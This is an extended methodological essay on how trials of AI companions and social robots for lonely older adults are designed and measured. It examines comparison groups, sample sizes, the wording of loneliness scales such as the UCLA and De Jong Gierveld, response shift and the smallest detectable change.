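When the waiting period ended, the control group had their own four weeks with the robot. If the robot service reduces loneliness by about 3 points, their loneliness should then fall by a similar amount.

Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, pooled the data from both groups' periods with the robot. Among 67 people, 34 of whom had received the robot immediately and 33 after a delay, loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points. The immediate group's fall of 3.7 is known from the original trial, so one can work out the other:

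(67 × 2.6 − 34 × 3.7) ÷ 33 ≈ 1.5

The delayed group therefore improved by 0.6 points while waiting and by about 1.5 points with the robot. With 33 people, an average change could easily be off by 2 points by chance, so the true effect could be 3 points or almost none.

The regression model in the same paper gives the opposite result. After adjusting for age, sex, starting loneliness and other characteristics, the immediate group improved by 3.16 points less than the delayed group (confidence interval 0.47 to 5.86), whereas it improved by about 2.2 points more based on the averages. Adjustment would have to shift the comparison by more than 5 points to reconcile the two, which is implausible because the groups were randomized and most of the other coefficients are small. Murayama and Takase find the result difficult to explain and suggest that the two periods may have differed, but such a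 difference would also show up in the averages. A simpler explanation would be that the two groups' labels were swapped in the analysis, although the paper contains no direct evidence of this.

The paper's main finding, that people with less social contact beforehand improved more, is also shaky. The difference was 2.14 points per category, with an interval of −4.31 to −0.04. Intervals from this kind of model should be symmetrical around the estimate, but this one would be only if its upper limit were +0.04. The interval for starting loneliness (−2.52, from −5.11 to −0.07) would likewise be symmetrical if its upper limit were +0.07. If the minus signs on the upper limits are misprints, both intervals include zero. Murayama and Takase are cautious about both associations. They point out that regression to the mean could explain why the loneliest people improved most, and that the analysis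 cannot attribute that association to the robot, so it is not a good basis for deciding who should receive a companion.

### What each comparison group rules out

A waiting list controls for the passage of time, but many things besides conversation change when a companion arrives. Somebody visits to set it up, there is a new object in the kitchen, and the day gains a routine. Bennett mentions that the man who video-called his niece on an Amazon Echo, like the other participants, had needed help to start using it. Other comparison groups can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of conversation.

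| Comparison group | What both groups have in common | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Time, regression to the mean, repeated questionnaires | The device, attention from staff, hope of benefit, disappointment at waiting |
| Usual care | The same, plus any existing activities and support | The device, attention from staff, hope of benefit |
| Short diary | The same as usual care, plus a daily task and a moment to reflect | Conversation, or simply spending longer on the task |
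| Game or device that does not talk | A new pastime or object, and help with using it | Conversation, or a preference for one pastime |
| Another talking system | A device and some conversation | Personality, emotional replies, pictures or personalisation |
| Human caller | Regular conversation | Whether the partner is a person, and what a person can do outside the conversation |

In loneliness research, using a waiting list as the comparison can make a companion look more effective than it is, because people who expect to receive one next month may put off joining a club or resent being left out. Usual care avoids the promise of a companion, but still only one group gets something new. In a shared building, the groups may also mix. In the danceSing Care trial, for example, people on the waiting list could join the sessions in the lounge.

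A trial with students shows how much a conclusion can depend on having more than one comparison group. UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to three daily activities for two weeks. One group chatted with "Sam", an AI friend the researchers had designed to listen and show concern. Another texted a fellow student they did not know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, and by about 2% both among those who kept a journal and among those who used the chatbot, which ran on the language model GPT-4o mini.

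Without the journal group, the chatbot's 2% might have looked like a small benefit. The journal group's result suggests that students would have improved that much anyway, or that any small daily task would have helped as much. The human group's result shows that two weeks of texting was long enough to change scores, so the chatbot's result was not simply due to a short trial or an insensitive questionnaire. The journal was not a perfect match for the chatbot, because writing one sentence takes less time than sending Sam eight to ten messages a day. That extra time could have explained a better result for the chatbot, but it matters less because the chatbot did no better than the journal.

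The human group had an advantage, however. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in person before they began to text, and that a third of the students in this group later exchanged contact details. Texting a person may work partly because that person can become a friend. Petrova also notes that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for a chatbot to help. The students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. Dunn suggests that companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as older adults, but a trial of students cannot confirm or refute this.

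*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which researchers asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. They found no overall difference in loneliness. Four weeks after the trial, they found that the games had been more habit-forming than the companion. Word games control for the pleasure of having something to do on a phone. For physical robots, the equivalent comparison is an object that looks similar but does less, like the plush toy that one group received in a trial of PARO.

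The voice-assistant trials with older people compared one talking device with another. Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Alexa to 34 people who lived alone in independent living facilities. For 12 weeks, 18 used a sound-only version and 16 used a version with a screen. Everyone followed the daily routine that Bennett describes, including calls to people they already knew. The average answer on the UCLA scale, which has 20 questions scored from 1 to 4, fell from 1.85 to 1.65. This equals a drop of 4 points on the full scale, about the same as in the robot group in Tokyo. But everyone had a device, so the trial cannot show how far loneliness would have fallen without one.

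The numbers are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Jones and colleagues give the average change as 0.27 rather than 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.39, which would make the standardised change about 0.7. Calculating it from only the before and after averages and standard deviations, and assuming a correlation of 0.5 as Satake and colleagues did, would give about 0.34.

Jones and colleagues found that loneliness fell by a median of 0.45 among people whose device had a screen, compared with 0.15 among those with a sound-only device. They suggest that pictures and sound together help older people take in information. The more obvious explanation may be that people with a screen could see their relatives when they called. The researchers assigned whole facilities to one device or the other to keep the groups apart, so differences between the buildings, such as a livelier social programme,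 could also explain the result. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a systematic review, lists the sound-only group as the "control arm". Readers who take this label literally could mistake the effect of adding a screen for the effect of having an AI companion.

*Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, 2025) describes a similar design in 50 people with chronic pain who lived alone. All received an Amazon Echo and were encouraged to start an Alexa routine twice a day for 12 weeks. In the standard group, Alexa gave a general greeting and offered everyone the same meditation, game, music and jokes. In the enhanced group, it greeted people by name and chose meditations for the site of their pain, music they liked and jokes in their preferred style. People in the enhanced group started an average of 127 routines out of a possible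 168, compared with 101 in the standard group.

This is the American trial in the loneliness analysis by Gou and colleagues. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, report that loneliness fell significantly in the enhanced group, which had personalised routines, and that depression fell significantly in both groups. A significant fall in one group does not show that it improved more than the other. If loneliness fell by 3 points with personalised routines and 2 points with standard ones, the first change could be significant and the second not, even though the difference between them might easily be due to chance. USC Ostrow's *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025) says that both groups became significantly less lonely, then repeats the result for the enhanced group specifically. Either way,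 the trial can only show what personalisation added. If Alexa relieved loneliness equally in both groups, the difference between them would be zero.

Comparing two conversational systems is the right choice if the question is which feature matters. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes with a companion chatbot, a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, or a chatbot that could do very little. All three groups typed to a machine, so a difference between the companion and the assistant would be good evidence that warmth matters, at least over 15 minutes.

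Some researchers compare people who use a device often with people who use it less. Zhang and Qin describe a study of 291 older people living alone in which frequent use of a smart speaker was associated with reduced loneliness two months later. This is much weaker evidence than a trial, despite the larger sample, because the participants decided how much to use the speaker. People whose mood or health is improving may talk more in general, including to the speaker.

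A trial can also take AI away instead of providing it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell in the 14-day group relative to the one-day group. Asking the control group to abstain for a day was sensible because both groups had then agreed to the same kind of request. The participants already used a general assistant and were willing to stop for $40 a week, so the result may not apply to an 85-year-old with a companion robot and few people to call. Still, the effect of a companion depends on what people would otherwise do with the time.

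For many older people, the alternative worth testing is a regular telephone call. Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, ran a randomised trial of such a programme, so a trial of this kind is clearly feasible. If a trial compared a companion only with a human caller and both groups improved by 3 points, the companion might be as good as the caller, or neither might have had any effect. The student trial avoided this ambiguity by including a journal group.

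### How many people a trial needs

Stricter comparisons usually leave less for the companion to add, so they need more participants. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

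| Difference on the UCLA scale, if the standard deviation is 10 | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points, as planned in Tokyo | 0.7 | about 32 |
| 3.1 points, as found in Tokyo | 0.31 | about 163 |
| 2 points | 0.2 | about 392 |

Murayama and Takase aimed for 36 people per group, which is 32 plus an allowance for 10% to drop out. Their difference of 3.1 points could reach significance with only 34 in each group because they compared changes in loneliness, whereas the formula is for a single comparison of scores at the end. Loneliness was so stable in their participants that the changes had a standard deviation of only about 5.6. A difference of 3.1 points is then 0.56 standard deviations, which about 50 people per group would be enough to detect. The trial was still somewhat too small, and small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

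Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces the required number in other trials too. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls by roughly half, from 163 to about 83 and from 392 to about 200. Assigning whole buildings, as Jones and colleagues did, increases the required number because residents of the same building tend to resemble each other. With ten participants per building and a modest resemblance (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), it rises by 45%, from 392 to about 570.

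By the same formula, the student trial, with about 99 people per group, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, not counting any gain from using the starting scores. Its result makes a large advantage for the chatbot over the journal unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. Trials with older people have mostly been much smaller. In the review by Satake and colleagues, the median intervention group had 18 people. Even with a comparison group of the same size, such a trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is about 9 points on the UCLA scale.

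### Language-model companions, Hyodol and ElliQ

Studies of language-model companions for older people have so far been small, and most have tested whether people like the companions and can use them. Zhang and Qin reviewed 32 studies published between 2020 and 2026. In one, 20 people had three conversations with ChatGPT over two weeks and completed the UCLA scale before and after. They found it engaging and supportive, but there was no comparison group. In another, 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka tried a robot that used a language model. They liked the idea of company but complained of slow replies and shallow conversation. A later version with GPT-4o answered faster and sounded more natural, but ratings of companionship barely changed. These studies are useful to designers, but they cannot show whether the companions reduce loneliness.

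Zhang and Qin describe two other recent studies of AI companions, both of people living alone. In a two-month Korean study, apparently *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), 30 people had a care robot and 30 did not. Loneliness, isolation and depression all improved more in the robot group. This is among the more encouraging results for older people, although Zhang and Qin say only that the researchers allocated people to the groups, not whether they did so at random. In a three-month study of 120 people, loneliness and anxiety improved with an AI voice chatbot, but Zhang and Qin mention no comparison group.

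*Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025) tested an AI that talks to residents of care facilities by telephone. The researchers approached 33 people and enrolled 28, of whom 23 completed four weeks. According to Zhang and Qin, depression and anxiety fell, particularly among people with the worst symptoms at the start. This might mean that the companion helps most where the need is greatest, but regression to the mean produces the same pattern in people who receive nothing.

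Hyodol, a Korean doll-shaped robot, featured in two of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed. In a more recent study, researchers sorted Hyodol users into three types by how they engaged with it. Zhang and Qin report that loneliness and depression fell in some of these groups, but not significantly. Dividing a sample into types leaves fewer people in each comparison, so the result is weak evidence either way.

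The best-known figure for ElliQ comes from a programme, not a randomised trial. Simbo AI's *Innovative Features of AI Technology That Foster Engagement and Well-Being*, a blog post by a company that sells AI telephone agents, mentions a "95% drop in loneliness" among more than 800 older people in New York. This cannot be a fall in scores on the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, because the largest possible drop is 75%. The figure may mean that 95% of the users who replied to a survey said they felt less lonely. Providers can learn from such a survey whether their customers are satisfied. But people who disliked the device may have returned it before anyone asked, and those who kept it can only guess how lonely they would have been without it.

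## What loneliness scales measure when the company is a machine

Most researchers who study AI companions measure loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which dates from 1978, when hardly anyone had talked to a machine. Questions about "companionship" or having someone to turn to had an obvious meaning then, but they may be ambiguous for somebody who chats to a robot every evening. A good comparison group does not remove this problem, because only the people who receive a companion have to decide whether to count it when they answer.

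### The UCLA scale and its short forms

*Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978) introduced a 20-item scale and supported its validity partly by linking scores to volunteering for a "loneliness clinic". Russell, Peplau and Cutrona's 1980 revision mixes lonely statements, such as "I feel left out", with reassuring ones, such as "There are people I can talk to". Murayama and Takase's Tokyo trial used Daniel Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), which rewords the statements as questions that begin "How often do you feel", with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores for the reassuring questions, then add up all the scores for a total between 20 and 80.

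*Evaluating measures to assess loneliness in autistic adults* points out that Version 3 has no recall period. One widow may answer about the past week and another about the years since her husband died. In a four-week trial, the second woman might report no change even if the past month had been much better. *Single-item versus scale* describes an alternative that does specify a period, a single question from a depression questionnaire about loneliness in the past week.

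Most reliability figures for the 20-item scale measure internal consistency, the agreement between answers to different questions. Internal consistency ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 in Russell's samples of students, nurses, teachers and older people. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* found 0.94 in older adults, and the figure was 0.91 at the start of the Tokyo trial.

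Twenty questions are a lot for a frail person, so researchers have produced shorter forms. *Psychometric analysis of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-6) in older adults* (Neto, 2014) tested a six-item form on 1,154 Portuguese people aged 60 to 90. The form had an internal consistency of 0.82 and correlated at 0.92 with an 18-item Portuguese version, although some of this agreement is automatic because the two forms share questions.

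Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, cut the scale to three questions for use over the telephone: how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. In early tests, people struggled to remember four answer options, so Hughes and colleagues reduced them to "hardly ever", "some of the time" and "often". Total scores range from 3 to 9. The three-question form had an internal consistency of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for the 20-item form in the same research, and the two forms correlated at 0.82.

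Hughes and colleagues first chose for their scale the three statements that best represented the main cluster of lonely feelings. They thought one of these, "I am unhappy being so withdrawn", was too complicated for a telephone interview, so they replaced it with the next best, "I lack companionship". The replacement was sensible in 2004, but in a trial of an AI companion it means that a third of the scale depends on whether the user thinks a machine can provide companionship.

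The short and long forms may also measure different things. In *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues analysed 21,589 people's answers to the 1980 version. They argue that it measures both lonely feelings and judgements about whether one has support and belongs to a community. They say the three-item form measures only the feelings and should not be called a short UCLA scale.

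Maher and colleagues recruited 352 people in pairs, mostly couples and friends. Each person filled in the questionnaires about themselves and then about their partner. The researchers compared each person's self-rating with their partner's rating of them, which let them estimate correlations without the distortion of individual answering habits. The three-item form correlated at 0.97 with the statement "I often feel lonely". A new three-item scale, which the researchers had built to mimic the 20-item one as closely as possible, correlated at 0.82 with that statement and at −0.84 with a measure of social support.

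Russell (1996) instead interpreted the scale as measuring a single dimension of loneliness, with the direction of the wording affecting the answers. The questions about support and community that Maher and colleagues selected are both worded positively, while all three questions in the form by Hughes and colleagues are worded negatively, so wording could explain some of the split. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because partners are unlikely to share a tendency to agree with positive statements. But the pairs had an average age of 32, and the split may be weaker or stronger among people of 80.

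If Maher and colleagues are right, a companion that makes people feel better without changing their relationships should lower the three-item score more than the 20-item score, relative to each score's spread. A review that pools different UCLA forms, as Satake and colleagues' did, would then average somewhat different outcomes.

### The De Jong Gierveld scale

The main alternative is the De Jong Gierveld scale, which has 11 statements. De Jong Gierveld and Van Tilburg published a six-item version in 2006, and in 2010 they reported how it performed on data from seven countries. Researchers can score emotional loneliness, which concerns feelings such as emptiness ("I experience a general sense of emptiness"), separately from social loneliness, which concerns the people one can rely on ("There are many people I can trust completely").

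People answer each statement "yes", "more or less" or "no". *Multidimensional Loneliness Scale* describes the usual scoring, in which "more or less" counts as a lonely answer whether the statement is worded negatively or positively. Each statement therefore scores 0 or 1, and the full scale runs from 0 to 11. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* describes similar two-category scoring for the six-item form, which runs from 0 to 6.

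This scoring is simple but can miss improvement. Someone who answers "yes" to a sense of emptiness in March and "more or less" in May has probably improved, but her score stays the same. The scores would therefore show no benefit even if a companion moved every user by one such step.

The two subscales are still useful in a trial of a companion. If emotional loneliness fell but social loneliness did not, that would suggest that users felt better but did not think they had more people to rely on. If both fell while users saw no more of anyone, some users might be counting the machine as a person, or might feel closer to the people they already knew. A single total score would hide this difference. However, each subscale has only three questions in the short form, so researchers would need a large trial to measure them precisely. Only one of the 12 loneliness studies in the review by Satake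 and colleagues used the De Jong Gierveld scale.

### Reliability in people with memory problems

People with mild-to-moderate dementia can usually complete a short loneliness scale. In the British cohort described in *Predictors and Correlates of Loneliness and Social Isolation in People With Dementia*, 1,435 of 1,537 people completed the six-item De Jong Gierveld scale at the start. The average score was 1.4 out of 6, both then and among those who completed the scale two years later. This is reassuring about the group, but individual scores could still have changed. If half the respondents had gone up a point at random and half had gone down a point, the average would have stayed the same.

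Different measures of loneliness can produce different results in the same people. *PREVALENCE OF LONELINESS AND ISOLATION AMONG PEOPLE WITH DEMENTIA AND THEIR CARERS* (Rippon, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) compared the De Jong Gierveld scale with a direct question about loneliness in this cohort. Among people with dementia, 79% did not rate themselves as lonely, but the scale classified only 65% as not lonely. The gap was larger among carers, at 71% and 39%. A better explanation than dementia is that people can lack anyone to trust without feeling lonely, or can feel lonely without wanting to admit it.

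Much of the evidence on reliability comes from people with good cognition. Hughes and colleagues had no loneliness scores for 344 people who were too ill or incapacitated to be interviewed themselves. Giraldo-Rodríguez, Álvarez-Cisneros and Agudelo-Botero (2023), in *Psychometric Properties of the 11-Item De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale*, tested that scale on 1,913 cognitively intact older Mexicans. The Tokyo trial excluded people with cognitive impairment, so its reliability of 0.91 may be too high for a trial in people with MCI. Researchers should estimate reliability in their own participants, for example by giving the scale twice, a week or two apart, before anyone receives a companion.

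Wording probably matters more in this group. In the 1980 version, a very lonely person has to answer "never" to "I do not feel alone", which is a double negative. In Version 3, the question is how often the person feels alone. But Version 3 still includes a question about feeling that people are "around you but not with you", which could confuse someone who takes it literally.

### Whether the machine counts

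In SPARQtools' copy of the *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, 14 of the 20 questions refer to other people. Seven of these use the word "people", as in "people you can talk to", and the rest use words such as "no one", "others" or "friends". Of the other six questions, two are about companionship and four are about feeling alone, left out, shy, and outgoing and friendly.

Two hypothetical widows, Joan and Margaret, receive the same AI companion and talk to it every evening. Both used to feel alone "always" and now feel alone "sometimes", which lowers each score by 1 point. Joan thinks only humans can be "people" or provide companionship, so her other answers stay the same. Margaret counts the machine, so her answers also improve by one step on lacking companionship, having no one to turn to, having no one who knows her well and having people to talk to. Her answer on being able to find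 companionship when she wants it improves by two steps.

Joan's score falls by 1 point and Margaret's by 7, although they feel the same relief. That 6-point gap is almost twice the 3.1-point difference between the groups in the Tokyo trial. Neither woman answered wrongly, because the instructions do not define what counts as company.

The question about finding companionship "when you want it" is especially awkward because it nearly describes the product. An AI companion is available at any hour, so anyone who counts it as companionship can reasonably answer "always". The name may also influence answers, since someone who has spent two months with a device everyone calls a companion may find it odd to say she lacks companionship.

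In the Tokyo trial, human operators wrote the robot's replies, so even Joan could have said truthfully that the robot gave her people to talk to. The trial therefore does not show how people interpret these questions when they use an autonomous system.

### The same answer on three forms

The ambiguity has a larger effect on a shorter scale. Suppose a user's answer to the companionship question improves by 2 points and her other answers stay the same. The table shows how large that improvement would look on each UCLA form. The standard deviations come from the American survey by Hughes and colleagues for the three-item form and from Neto's Portuguese sample for the six-item form. For the 20-item form, the table uses 10, which Murayama and Takase took from an earlier trial.

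| Form | Possible total | 2 points as a share of the range | Standard deviation | 2 points in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 items | 3–9 | 33% | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| 6 items | 6–24 | 11% | 3.83 | 0.5 |
| 20 items | 20–80 | 3% | 10 | 0.2 |

On the three-item form, the 2-point improvement is a third of the range and could change how researchers classify the user. Some researchers count people as lonely if they score above 6, so a woman who went from 7 to 5 would no longer count as lonely, even though she felt left out and isolated as often as before. On the 20-item form, the same 2 points would hardly be noticeable.

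The comparison is slightly unfair to the short form, because 2 points on that form means going from "often" to "hardly ever", while on the longer forms it could mean going from "often" to "rarely". But even if only half the users improved by one step, and only on the companionship question, the average three-item score would fall by 0.5 points, or 0.37 standard deviations. That is about the same as the pooled within-group improvement of 0.35 that Satake and colleagues found.

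Answers to "I lack companionship" also seem to be unstable. When Maher and colleagues repeated the three-item scale after 10 to 14 days, scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.72 for the total but only 0.47 for this item. Their participants were mostly young and chose from six levels of agreement, so the figures may differ in older people. Still, they give little support for relying on the companionship item in a small trial.

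A longer scale reduces the influence of any one question but does not remove the problem, as Margaret's 7 points show. Researchers could publish the average change for each question alongside the total. If nearly all the improvement came from questions about companionship, readers would at least know that the result depended on what users meant by that word. Asking people directly how often they feel lonely would avoid the word, but some people are reluctant to say they are lonely.

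### Finding out how users read the questions

The simplest way to find out what users mean is to ask them. In a cognitive interview, a participant thinks aloud while filling in the questionnaire, as people with dementia did in Kinchin and colleagues' study of quality-of-life scales. An interviewer could ask a companion user whom she had in mind when she said there were people she could talk to. Twenty such interviews would show whether users like Margaret exist, though not how common each interpretation was. The older validation studies cannot show this, because Hughes and colleagues used survey data from around 2002, and Neto tested general questionnaires on people from shopping centres and community groups.

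Researchers with a larger sample can test for measurement invariance, which means that equally lonely people give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. The usual model for each question is:

answer = a + b × loneliness + error

Here a is the general level of answers to the question and b is how strongly those answers depend on loneliness. The scale is invariant if a and b are the same for people with and without an AI companion. Suppose equally lonely people average 2.6 on the companionship question without an AI companion and 2.1 with one, and b is the same in both groups. Then a is 0.5 lower among companion users, and half a point of any improvement on that question reflects how they interpret it rather than how lonely they are.

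To judge who is "equally lonely", researchers using the test need some questions whose meaning stays clear when the respondent has an AI companion, and a question about feeling left out might be one. The test also usually needs hundreds of people, far more than most companion trials have had, so researchers would have to combine answers from many trials.

*Loneliness among dementia caregivers* (Ali, Al-Dossary and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the three-item loneliness scale works the same way for different groups of people who care for someone with dementia. It did for men and women, but not for carers in different countries. If nationality can change how people answer these three questions, living with a talking machine might too.

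High internal consistency would not rule this out, because if Margaret counts the machine in all her answers about company, those answers will agree closely.

### Whether felt relief is enough

Even if researchers solved the wording problem and found that companion users really felt less lonely, people would still disagree about whether the companion had worked.

One view is that loneliness is a feeling, so relief counts whatever its source. People accept that a dog can make a widow less lonely, even though it isn't a person. If she says her evenings are easier since a robot arrived, she is the best judge of that. Loneliness is also fairly weakly linked to the outward facts of a person's life. Hughes and colleagues looked at facts such as marriage, living arrangements and volunteering, and none explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness. It would therefore be odd to dismiss a person's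 improvement because her circumstances had stayed the same.

The opposing view is that loneliness has a purpose. Hughes and colleagues say that people need closeness and company, and describe loneliness as a set of feelings that "motivates one to seek the fulfillment of these needs". On this view, a machine that removes the feeling may be like a painkiller that lets a patient walk on a broken ankle. A woman who is no longer lonely in the evenings might score better on a loneliness scale but stop ringing her sister, and then have nobody to drive her to hospital when she falls ill.

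The painkiller comparison is strongest for people who could have more human contact if they sought it. A housebound man of 92 whose friends have all died can do little with the urge to go out and meet people, so relieving his loneliness may be plainly good for him. For a woman who could phone her sister, whether relief is good depends on whether she still phones. A loneliness scale cannot show this, so a trial also needs to measure human contact.

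Even if contact did not change, people would still disagree about whether someone can need human relationships without feeling the lack of them. Some think everyone needs them. Others think that a person who feels no lack has no such need, so the man in the introduction who likes going weeks without a visitor is missing nothing. No trial can settle this, but researchers can make clear which claim their trial supports. A fall in lonely feelings is good evidence that a companion relieved loneliness in the ordinary sense, but not that it met a need for human relationships.

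If Maher and colleagues are right that the 20-item UCLA scale mixes feelings with judgements about one's network, it is not ideal for measuring either one. Readers who care about felt relief would want a measure of lonely feelings alone, while those who care about relationships would want the support questions reported separately and would need to know that users were answering about people rather than the machine.

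### When the respondent's standard changes

Joan's standards may change between March and May, even if she reads every word the same way both times. Researchers call this response shift. It can change a person's score when their experience has stayed the same, or hide a real change in experience.

Response shift, a change in how people judge their own state, can make a companion look more effective than it is. Suppose Joan expects her son to call every Sunday and feels neglected when he forgets. After two months of talking to the companion every night, she no longer expects the calls. Her son calls no more often than before, but she now reports that she "rarely" feels left out.

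A change in what a person means by "sometimes" can also make a companion look less helpful than it is. In March, Joan is used to silent evenings, so when she has four in a week she answers that she "sometimes" lacks companionship. By May, she is used to having someone or something to talk to. When the device breaks down for two evenings in a week, that feels like a long time, and she again answers "sometimes". Her score shows no improvement, although her silent evenings have halved.

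Comparing companion users with a randomised waiting list removes regression to the mean from the between-group effect. It does not remove response shift caused by the companion, because people who are waiting have no companion to alter their expectations.

One way to look for response shift is a "then-test". At the end of the trial, researchers ask people to rate how lonely they were at the start, using their present standards. Suppose a woman scored 50 at the start and 45 at the end, but now rates her earlier self at 55. By her current standards she has improved by 10 points, and the 5-point difference between her two ratings of the start is an estimate of the shift. The method depends on memory, so it is a poor choice for people with MCI. People who are grateful for the device may also exaggerate how lonely they were before. Interviewing participants at the start and end about what they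 expect from family and friends would be slower, but the results would be easier to interpret.

By the usual definition of loneliness, someone who comes to want less from other people really is less lonely, so not every change in standards is an error. Joan's lower expectations of her son count as relief on the first view of loneliness and as a warning sign on the second.

### How large a change has to be

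Scores also vary by chance. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the random error in one person's score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With the standard deviation of 10 that Murayama and Takase used in planning their trial, and the reliability of 0.91 that they found, this is 10 × √0.09, or 3 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the smallest change that researchers can reliably detect in one person is larger:

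smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 3 ≈ 8.3 points

If a woman's score falls by 5 points, nobody can be confident that she has become less lonely, because error alone would often produce a change that large. For example, she might have slept badly before the first questionnaire. A care service would be wrong to use such a change to decide whether she should keep her companion.

By the same formula, using the standard deviations and reliabilities from Neto and from Hughes and colleagues, the smallest detectable change is about 4.5 points on the six-item form and just under 2 points on the three-item form. A user who went from "often" to "hardly ever" on the companionship question alone would therefore pass the threshold on the three-item form. Random error would then be an unlikely explanation, but the user may only have begun to count the machine as company, without becoming less lonely.

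Much smaller changes can be detected in a group average because random errors partly cancel out. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the error in one person's change has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The error in the average change of 34 people has a standard deviation of 4.2 ÷ √34, or about 0.7 points. People also differ in how much they really change, which adds uncertainty. Even so, averaging allowed the Tokyo trial to detect a difference of 3.1 points, though a change of that size in one participant would have meant very little.

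Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If half the users in a companion group answered like Margaret and the other half like Joan, the group's average would fall by 3 points more than if everyone had answered like Joan. That extra fall is about as large as the Tokyo effect, and a larger sample would not remove it, only estimate it more precisely.

The 8-point figure may be too low. The reliability of 0.91 measures internal consistency at one sitting, so it misses most day-to-day variation. If Joan had argued with her neighbour that morning, all 20 answers might be gloomier but still agree with each other. A retest correlation, from giving the scale to the same people twice, includes this variation. For Version 3 it was 0.73 over a year, which would make the standard error 5.2 points and the smallest detectable change about 14.

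But 14 points is probably too high for a short trial, because some people become more or less lonely over a year, and the calculation treats all of that change as error. The 1978 version also had a retest correlation of 0.73 over two months, which suggests that not all of the variation is slow, genuine change. The best figure for an eight-week trial would come from retesting older people after a week or two, when their loneliness has had little time to change. Until researchers have that figure for their own participants, 8 points is best treated as a minimum.

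A trial can detect a change that is too small to matter to the people in it. To estimate the smallest change that matters, called the minimal important difference, researchers can ask people at the end of a study whether they feel less lonely, then average the change in score among those who say "a little". The 7 points that Murayama and Takase planned for did not come from a study of this kind. A rule of thumb in quality-of-life research is that a change of half a standard deviation matters to people, which would be 5 points on the 20-item scale. By that standard, the average benefit in Tokyo was too small to matter, but the rule is crude and does not come from studies of lonely people with companions.

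An average can also hide large benefits for a minority of users. If a third of users improved by 9 points and the rest did not change, the average improvement would be 3 points, the same as if everyone had improved by 3. Researchers who have agreed on a minimal important difference can report how many people in each group reached it. They still need the comparison group, because with errors this large, some people on a waiting list will improve by 5 points by chance.

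## What anxiety scales can detect

An AI companion might calm someone for an hour, make a lifelong worrier less prone to worry, or help someone recover from an anxiety disorder. A scale that can detect one of these changes may miss the others.

### Momentary anxiety, proneness and disorder

State anxiety is how anxious someone feels at a particular moment, and trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to become anxious. A usually calm man may have high state anxiety while he waits for biopsy results, and a woman who has worried all her life may feel calm while she feeds the birds. Neither necessarily has an anxiety disorder, which a clinician diagnoses when fear or worry is persistent and severe enough to cause distress or disrupt everyday life.

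The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) separately measures passing anxiety (state) and lasting anxiety (trait), with statements such as "I feel calm" and "I am tense". The other common scales cover the past week or two, so they measure something between the two. A high score on one of them suggests a disorder but is not enough to diagnose one. On all the scales in the table, higher scores mean more anxiety.

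| Scale | Period covered | Questions | Range | Common cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAI, state half | Now | 20, or 6 in a short form | 20–80 | 30 (low to moderate) |
| STAI, trait half | In general | 20 | 20–80 | None in general use |
| HADS, anxiety half | Past week | 7 | 0–21 | 8 (possible disorder), 11 (probable) |
| GAD-7 | Past two weeks | 7 | 0–21 | 5 (mild), 10 (moderate), 15 (severe) |
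| Geriatric Anxiety Inventory (GAI) | Past week | 20 | 0–20 | 9 |
| Rating Anxiety in Dementia (RAID) | Past two weeks | 18 | 0–54 | 11 or 12 |

The GAD-7 is a general screening questionnaire for adults, but older adults also seem to answer it consistently. *Latent profile analysis of depressive symptoms among Chinese older adults with disabilities* reports an internal consistency of 0.92.

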